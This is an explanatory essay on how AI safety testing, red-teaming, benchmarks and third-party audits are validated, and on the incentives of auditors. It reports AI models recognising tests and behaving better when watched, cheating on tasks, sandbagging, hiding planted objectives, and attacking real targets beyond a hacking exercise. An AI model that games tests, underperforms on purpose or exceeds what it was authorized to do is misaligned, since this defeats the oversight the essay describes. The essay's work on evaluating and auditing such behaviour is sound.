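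Suppose a model gets through 1,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = .05, so p = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last step works because the natural logarithm of .05 is almost exactly −3, and the result is called the rule of three. For 1,000 trials with no failures, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The model's true failure rate may well be lower, but the test hasn't shown that.

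| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

For a harm that would be intolerable even once in a billion uses, a tester would need about three billion clean trials.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, and red-team trials are neither. Testers tend to work from a limited number of ideas. If a red team has 20 ideas and tries each in 50 different wordings, it has run 1,000 trials, but a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones. A standard correction for this kind of clustering is:

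effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per idea and ρ is the correlation between results within an idea. With a correlation of .5, the 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to nearly 8%. If every wording of an idea gave the same result, the team would in effect have run 20 trials.

Red teams look for failures on purpose, so their success rate will usually be far higher than the failure rate among ordinary users, who mostly want help with everyday tasks. But it could be lower than the success rate of a real attacker with more skill or patience. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of working, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

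Test results can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitoring system missed under 1% of harmful actions when researchers used standard attacks, and up to 23% when they prepared the attacks better.

Failures are more informative than clean records, since even one proves that a fault exists. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 43 trials of a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, giving it internet access and turning off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the trials the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

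The behaviour appeared in 21% of AISI's runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. At a rate of 21%, a single run would have had a 79% chance of missing the behaviour, and AISI would have needed 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who tries each scenario two or three times could easily miss a fault like this, even though it is not rare.

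### Whether two red teams would find the same faults

Agreement between assessors, such as two graphologists, doesn't prove that they are right, but if two red teams report quite different faults in the same model, neither report can be complete. In 2024, red teams had little standard practice to make their results comparable. Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed red-teaming in industry and research and found that exercises varied in their purpose, what they examined, how testers worked and what happened to the results. They warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

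The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first team finds a faults, the second finds b, and c appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = a × b / c

Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15. If they have ten in common, the estimated total number of faults is 30, and the teams found 25 of them. If they have only two in common, the estimate is 150, and the teams found 33. A company that published only the combined list would seem to have done better in the second case, because the list is longer.

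This method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. But both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Teams that read the same papers on how to break models would have the same problem. Even a low estimate would be more useful to a buyer than a list of faults with no indication of how many were missed, and a large developer can afford a second team. Planting known faults and counting how many a team finds is a more direct check.

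There is some evidence that assessors agree on coarser judgments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. Their agreement is mildly reassuring because a company and a government institute have different incentives. But both were investigating the same incident, and it is easier to agree on which model is worst than on how dangerous it is.

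### What benchmarks measure

Developers also publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A score shows how a model did on that set, but people usually want to draw a wider conclusion, for example that the model is good at reasoning or is harmless. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the quality it is meant to measure.

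*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found many weaknesses in how researchers defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure. Only about 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Without them, readers can easily mistake luck for progress. If one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 83% on a different 200 of the same difficulty, the gap is within the margin expected from chance alone.

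AI researchers have borrowed two standard checks on construct validity from psychology. Tests that measure the same quality should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, for which there are many benchmarks. If they all measure the same ability, their scores should correlate somewhat.

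The simplest model of this treats a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = λ × ability + error

When scores and ability are in standard units, λ is the correlation between the benchmark and the underlying ability. If two benchmarks measure only that ability and their errors are unrelated, their correlation should equal the product of their λ values. Two mathematics benchmarks with a λ of .8 each would correlate at .64. If both correlated at .62 with a test of general knowledge, there would be little reason to think they measured mathematics in particular. HireVue's interview scores for supposedly different skills had the same problem.

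*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety without having done anything specifically to improve it. Such a benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may give fewer dangerous wrong answers. But it adds little to what buyers already know from capability scores, and it provides almost no information about harms that get worse as models become more capable.

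A benchmark can also hide how consistent a model is. If a model answers 97% of the questions correctly on a single try and its errors are independent, it will get the same question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (.97⁵). Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a single question and checks the answer can rely on the first, but a company that lets an agent take hundreds of steps without supervision should care more about the second. The same arithmetic applies to a model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time.

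### Models that recognize a test

Applicants who fill in a personality questionnaire know that an employer will read it, so they can polish their answers. AI models can also detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently as a result.

AISI published its latest findings on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

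The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the test results are misleading. A model can consider that it may be in a test without concluding that it is, and it might raise the same possibility during ordinary work. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic lets its models remark that they may be in a test but asks them to behave the same either way. If a model suspected a test everywhere and therefore always behaved well, its test results would be accurate. Results become misleading when a model behaves differently if it believes it is being tested, and believes this more often in tests than in real use.

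A small experiment suggests that at least one recent model does change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
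|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about three-fifths as often as the older one without the sentence, and about an eighth as often with it. A tester whose setup made its purpose obvious would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement. peralice called the work very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days, used one artificial task, and tried only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work.

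To measure how often models are aware of being tested, Anthropic's researchers examined transcripts from its automated behaviour audits with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

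Test awareness could have a large effect on an audit's results. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds ten cases of bad behaviour, or 1%. In 430 of the transcripts, awareness of the test shaped a choice, and all ten bad cases are among the other 570. If the model would have behaved badly at the same rate in the 430 without that awareness, the true rate is about 1.8%. If awareness prevented bad behaviour in all 430, the true rate is 44%. That worst case is implausible, but the audit alone can't show how far it is from the truth. Missing data on applicants' race caused the same difficulty in New York.

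Faking also harms hiring tests and safety tests differently. If every applicant exaggerates by ten points, their ranking stays the same, so the employer hires the same people. The test loses validity only if some exaggerate more than others. Safety testers usually want to know whether a model's rate of bad behaviour is low enough in absolute terms, so faking matters even if every model improves its behaviour by the same amount during the test. The two versions of Fable also responded very differently to the extra sentence, so comparisons between models aren't reliable either.

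Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

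Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against excusing bad behaviour in a simulation, even if the model recognized the simulation. In the original incident, the model's reasoning also described the targets as simulated, but they were real. Testers should therefore treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning contains an excuse. This makes bad results easier to interpret than good ones, which could come from either good training or recognition of the test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

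### What testers can do with a model but not with an applicant

AI testers have several advantages over psychologists. A developer can start any number of identical copies of a model, give half of them one extra sentence and compare the results, as peralice did. Nobody can do this with a job applicant, who remembers the first interview when the second begins, so psychologists have to measure faking by comparing different people, or the same people at different times.

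AI tests are also much faster to repeat. An employer may need years to hire enough people for one validation study, while a developer can often run a test hundreds of times in a day. Long tasks with the strongest models are still expensive, as peralice complained. Repetition mainly improves reliability. A thousand runs give a precise estimate of how a model behaves in a scenario, but they don't show whether the scenario resembles the situations where the model might do harm.

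An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have worked, but a developer can keep running a model it decided not to release in simulations, or compare it with the released version on the same tasks. This removes some of the range restriction that makes hiring tests hard to validate, although simulated work is an imperfect substitute for real use. Investigators can also replay an AI incident with one detail changed, as AISI did, whereas a shop can't replay a theft to see whether a different manager would have prevented it.

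Access to a model's internals may be the largest advantage AI testers have. An interviewer can only guess whether a candidate is sincere, while Anthropic's researchers could look for signs of test awareness that the model never put into words. But these readings also need validation. An AI judge decides whether a reading connects to a choice, and if it judges badly, the scores will be wrong. It would help to test the method on models deliberately trained to hide something, because researchers would already know the right answer.

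Identical copies also have a serious drawback. A bad hire can usually do only as much damage as one person can, but if a test misses a fault in a popular model, every copy has that fault.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies combine all of this evidence when they decide how risky a model is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against their developers' intentions. The argument includes claims that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the harm. One limitation Anthropic listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

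Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

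That last doubt matters most for validation. A smoke alarm without a battery stays silent when there is no fire, so silence alone doesn't show that an alarm works. Trusting Anthropic's methods would likewise require knowing what they would have shown if a model had been dangerous.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

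METR had reached similar verdicts before. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's misalignment tests were, since evaluation awareness might have weakened them.

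A third review, published in May 2026, shows that a conclusion can be right even when some of the evidence offered for it is poor. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

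METR's agreement doesn't validate Anthropic's methods, because METR supported several of Anthropic's conclusions for reasons that didn't come from Anthropic's alignment tests. Similarly, a graphologist can make a reasonable prediction from what an applicant wrote rather than from the handwriting, but that prediction isn't evidence that graphology works.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model. In November 2026, METR had much greater access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But this time METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

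## The market for audits and certificates of AI companies

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, is a non-profit, but most assessors of AI companies are businesses, and many of them mainly do other work. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a UK government study of the British market, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance and that only 84 of them specialized in it.

### Who sells, who buys and who pays

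The customer is usually the AI company being assessed, which can buy a search for faults, a test for a particular danger, a report on its controls or a certificate for its procedures. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a speaker named Ahmad said OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. It recruits a network of red-teamers to find new risks, has specialists such as government institutes assess particular subjects, and supports research into better evaluations.

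| Seller or provider | Example | What the AI company gets | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | METR | Tests of a model, or a review of the company's own risk report | Donors |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Tests before release | Taxpayers |
| Accounting or security firm | Schellman | A certificate or a report on controls | The AI company |
| Start-up | AI Underwriting Company | A certificate for an AI agent | The AI company |

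METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to their models. An assessor that is paid by its clients generally has more to lose by upsetting one if it has few others. Only a few companies train the most capable models. A specialist that audited three of them for equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left, while a security firm with 1,000 equal clients would lose 0.1%. Even at a large firm, though, the partner who manages a client's account may be reluctant to upset that client.

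### Certificates for procedures and for agents

To get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a company writes policies for managing AI, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and chooses from 38 controls, explaining any it leaves out. A certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the company does what it wrote. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. International rules bar certifiers from advising a company on the management system they certify, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the expertise they need.

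These rules deal with some obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the certifier. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, so one company could release a far more dangerous model than another with the same certificate.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard from the AI Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance. It requires technical tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the company and the AICPA, the accountants' body. The offering combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, the kind at the centre of the accusations against Delve, and includes new tests every quarter.

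Testing an agent gives customers more direct evidence than inspecting its developer's paperwork. Quarterly tests are much better than yearly ones, but they can still fall behind the agent's updates. If a developer updates its agent every two weeks, the tested version will be in use for about two weeks of the thirteen-week quarter. Most updates probably make no difference to safety, but customers can't tell which ones do. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, with automated monitoring between the deeper assessments.

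### Skills and access in the British market

The UK government's 2025 roadmap called the quality of AI assurance unclear and described shortages of skills and information. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law and auditing, and few people know all three. Assessors also struggle to learn enough about a system's training data, design and management, because companies want to protect their secrets. The government thought certifying or registering individual professionals was a more realistic first step than accrediting firms, since the field had few agreed standards for accreditation.

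Limited access makes it harder to tell skilled assessors from unskilled ones. If a company shows its assessors only a summary of its safety tests, an expert and a beginner may write similar reports. A customer who compared them would have little reason to pay more for the expert.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much evidence supports an audit. They consider level 1 the peak of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine more of the organization. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors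 could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A simple calculation shows why the level matters to someone who reads a favourable report. Let b be the share of companies with a serious fault and d the chance that an audit finds it. If auditors never report a fault that isn't there, then:

share of clean reports that hide a fault = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

Suppose one company in five has a serious fault. The results for audits of different strength are as follows.

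| Chance that the audit finds the fault | Share of clean reports that hide one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

A clean report from an audit with a 30% chance of finding a serious fault should hardly change a customer's mind, while one from an audit with an 80% chance rules out most of the danger. Companies that passed either audit could announce that an independent auditor had found no serious faults. If a company is deliberately hiding something, an auditor who relies on its statements may have almost no chance of finding it.

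Labelling each report with its level would help readers tell these audits apart. But the levels rank audits by their access, their breadth and how much they trust the company, and nobody knows how the chance of finding a fault rises from one level to the next. Auditors who see more seem very likely to find more, but researchers would still have to check that with data, as psychologists did with hiring tests.

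### The White House accord

The demand for outside auditors rose suddenly on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes the four layers of checks that they agreed to set up:

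- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

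The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though its two-page text says the measures might one day become law.

It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

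The order of these dates is odd, since companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the audit standards are due. This could be useful, because an auditor can point out that a proposed standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards or design the controls will later judge its own work. The standards are also internal, so each company could set its own, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common practices.

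The auditor's job is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much bigger task. The contract between the company and the auditor will probably define the job.

### Who counts as independent

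The accord requires the external auditor to be independent. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She describes an assessor that agrees to examine only a narrow part of a system and then issues a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system.

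New York City's rules on hiring software at least define independence. Brundage and colleagues suggested further safeguards in January 2026, eight months before the accord. Under their proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms.

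Desai has an obvious interest in this argument. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, and it issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If companies had to use accredited assessors, Schellman would gain an advantage over start-ups and perhaps over non-profits. But anyone can check her complaint against a two-page document, and a critic who doesn't sell audits has made a similar complaint. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

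Her proposed remedies deserve more scepticism than her complaint. They include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Qualifications can keep out incompetent assessors, but they do little about competent ones who have a reason not to do the work. Gujarat's pollution auditors, for example, were certified and still invented readings. Disclosing a conflict warns the reader but doesn't remove the conflict.

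### Sellers' incentives

Publishers of hiring tests could choose which validity coefficients to print, but assessors of AI companies have hardly any to choose from, so they sell their services on reputation, qualifications and method. Selective reporting of validation data therefore explains little about this market so far. However, a seller with no validation data gives buyers even less to go on than one with flattering data.

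The more serious problem is that a paid assessor wants to keep its client. The earlier calculation about shading reports applies to any firm that an AI company hires under the accord, and the accusations against Delve illustrate what critics fear. But there is no direct evidence that auditors of the leading AI companies shade their reports. Nobody has rechecked a frontier AI audit the way engineers rechecked audits in Gujarat, so for now the case rests on a fairly close analogy with other industries.

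Assessors also help shape opinion about how much assessment is needed. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, former OpenAI staff set up AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, to develop standards for audits. At least nine of the 48 people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* worked for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions or the AI Underwriting Company, all of which test or certify AI systems or do closely related work. They know the subject well, but several of their employers would gain from more demand for audits. However, the paper also recommends that outsiders study the quality of audits and publish the results, which a seller interested only in more business would be unlikely to suggest.

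### What buyers and readers can check

An AI company that buys an audit may be able to judge the audit's quality quite well, since its own engineers know where the weak points are. The directors on its board committee are less able to judge it, because they will depend on managers and auditors to explain the technical findings, and the managers may well have chosen the auditors.

Customers know even less. Desai advises executives to find out who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. These sensible questions could expose a narrow audit, but they won't reveal how likely the auditor was to notice a fault, which is the d in the formula above. An employer can at least see how its new staff perform, whereas a customer who buys AI software may never see the kind of failure a safety audit is meant to prevent.

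Outsiders have an advantage that buyers of hiring tests lacked, because anyone can try to break a model that is on sale and researchers can publish the methods that work. An auditor who passed a model with glaring faults could soon look foolish. But this check works only for faults that are visible from outside. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products, and that such information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses its unreleased models, guards them against theft or decides that one is safe enough.

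### Audits as a signal

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the basic idea of the accord was to "give the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as the companies intend (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The remark sounds like signalling, but it doesn't show that the companies are indifferent to accuracy, because a thorough audit would also give people confidence, and with better reason.

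The timing of the accord suggests some need for reassurance. Mascellino connects its language on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. These incidents also gave the companies a practical reason to want better controls, so both explanations fit here too.

How the companies use the auditors' reports would be more informative. In Mascellino's summary, the reports go to a board committee, with no mention of publication. If they stay private, the public will know that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found. The company would then benefit from any reassurance that hiring an auditor gives the public, even if the findings were bad. Because all six companies made the same promise, customers can't use it to tell which of them is the most careful.

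Private reports might be more honest, though, because a company has less reason to want a flattering report if no customer will read it. The board committee is also supposed to make sure that problems get fixed, so a company that filed the report and ignored its findings would be breaking the accord. It would help to know how often an external auditor's finding delays a release or changes a safeguard. If that never happens over several years and many models, either the companies are remarkably safe or the audits are a formality.

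Signalling explains why companies buy certificates better than it explains why they buy private red-teaming. Preparing for a certificate may improve a company's procedures, but the certificate itself is useful mainly because other people can see it. Signalling can't explain private red-teaming, which makes sense only if the company wants the information.

### Why companies don't buy more

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* describes independent assurance as underused, although AI companies should be buying a great deal of it if an assessment is a cheap way to look responsible. (Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include several large AI companies.) The paper attributes demand for assurance to regulation, liability or market expectations, whereas employers bought graphology and integrity tests without anyone requiring them to.

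An employer has to choose among applicants, and a test helps it do so. An AI company also has to decide whether to release a model, but it can run its own tests, usually with better access than an outsider would have. The applicant bears most of the discomfort of a hiring test, by answering personal questions and perhaps being rejected. An AI company that hires an auditor has to open its records, risk exposing its secrets and perhaps receive a damaging report that could later be used in court. On these grounds alone, one would expect AI companies to be more reluctant to buy audits than employers are to buy hiring tests.

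The people who would benefit from an audit are also too scattered to pay for it. Suppose an audit of a model costs $200,000 and is worth $500 to each of the model's 1,000 business customers. The audit would be worth $500,000 in total, but no single customer would pay for it. The developer could pay and recover the cost by raising its price to each customer by $200, but only if customers believed the audit was any good.

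Partnership on AI expects demand for AI assurance to grow as its quality improves. The trouble may be that buyers cannot easily judge that quality, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers of AI assurance may be more suspicious than employers were of the assessments they bought, which would be an advantage.

But hidden quality can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't stop software companies from buying SOC 2 reports, which their large customers insist on. Until the accord, hardly anyone with that much power had insisted on an outside safety audit of a frontier model. If this is right, a powerful customer or government can raise demand for audits without improving their quality. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and they list growing quickly without losing quality as one of the main challenges. The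 December deadlines leave little time to do this, because six of the world's largest technology companies agreed to hire auditors within 28 days and few people have the necessary skills.

Insurers might also insist on audits, but Partnership on AI warns that insurance is "not a ready-made lever". Before insurers can do much to promote AI assurance, they need much of what it currently lacks, such as trustworthy assessors. Insurance also deals mainly with legal liability, so insurers have little reason to care about harms nobody can sue over.

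Weak demand for outside audits is some evidence against the signalling explanation. If these audits made AI companies look much better, the companies would have bought more of them before the White House asked. Perhaps they thought they already got most of the benefit from a certificate for their procedures, which exposes fewer secrets than a deep audit.

### Assessors who publish bad news

Some assessors publish findings that are presumably unwelcome to AI companies, such as METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report and the UK AI Security Institute's findings on Mythos 5. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in its own report on the model and released a later version after more training. These results show that the market doesn't depend only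 on flattering clients.

Funding is part of the explanation. METR is funded by donations and the institute by taxes, so neither loses a fee when it criticizes a company. In the shading rule, the income they lose by being honest is close to zero. But a company can still refuse to let an assessor test its next model. An assessor without access has little to publish, so it might soften a report to keep its access, even if the company has never paid it.

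Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review but chose not to. This speaks well of Anthropic, but readers depended on the company's restraint. The published criticisms are also a selected sample. If other companies have blocked reports or declined to commission them, the public record will make AI companies look more tolerant of criticism than they are. It would be more reassuring if the assessor secured a contractual right to publish before starting work.

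Reputation probably affects non-profits more than large audit firms. METR's readers are mostly researchers, officials and other AI companies, many of whom can spot a weak argument, and METR would lose their attention if it became known for easy reviews. A certifier's customers may only want to know whether a company has the certificate. The good record of a few non-profits is therefore limited evidence about the auditors that companies will hire to assess them under the accord, though those auditors may be just as honest.

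### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1

The most expensive unfavourable test result of 2026 may have come from OpenAI's own staff. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized.

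This is good evidence that safety tests are not only for show, since a bad result led OpenAI to keep a major product off the market. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, for its own decision, and had no outside client to please, so we can learn little from the case about whether a hired auditor would have reported the bad result.

Several things may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had already disclosed an incident in which its models reached beyond a test environment, so another failure could have been very damaging. The delay also turned out to be short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI attributed slower releases to its stricter requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The same choice would have been much harder for a company with no successor nearly ready, or with a competitor about to overtake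 it.

News of the decision also came out the day before the accord, and it made OpenAI look careful. Even if the company welcomed that, giving up a release is a large sacrifice to make for an impression, and a careless company would be less willing to make it. It is harder to know whether the tests were right, because the public will never see how GPT-6.1 would have behaved in ordinary use.

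## Arrangements that make assessors answerable for accuracy

Most assessors of AI can be wrong without finding out or losing anything. Some proposed remedies would measure how often assessors are right. Others would change who pays them or what they lose when they are wrong.

### Planting a flaw and counting who finds it

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when a model misbehaves naturally, researchers often don't know the full truth about it. They can instead plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Such trials help buyers, who otherwise can't tell a good auditor from a bad one, by estimating the chance that an audit finds a serious fault (the unknown d in the earlier calculation about clean reports).

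In the best-known trial, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could study its internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it. One team's failure might just reflect who was on it, but the result is worrying because outside assessors often have no more access than that team had.

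Human auditors can't repeat a trial once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same problem in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. A different agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models. Because it was tested on only ten behaviours, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

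A good trial of auditors includes harmless models, because an auditor who condemned every model would never miss a flaw. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could spot models that hide an ability during a test, or "sandbag". One group prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and could add odd but harmless habits such as overusing double negatives. A second group studied the models for 160 staff hours and classified only one correctly, wrongly accusing all three harmless models. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

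The second group's most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer, which restored the sandbagging models' hidden abilities. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to tell the two kinds apart.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem. The researchers tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within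 two hours.

A company that relied only on the agent's own summary and scores would have caught just one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others when it combined the results.

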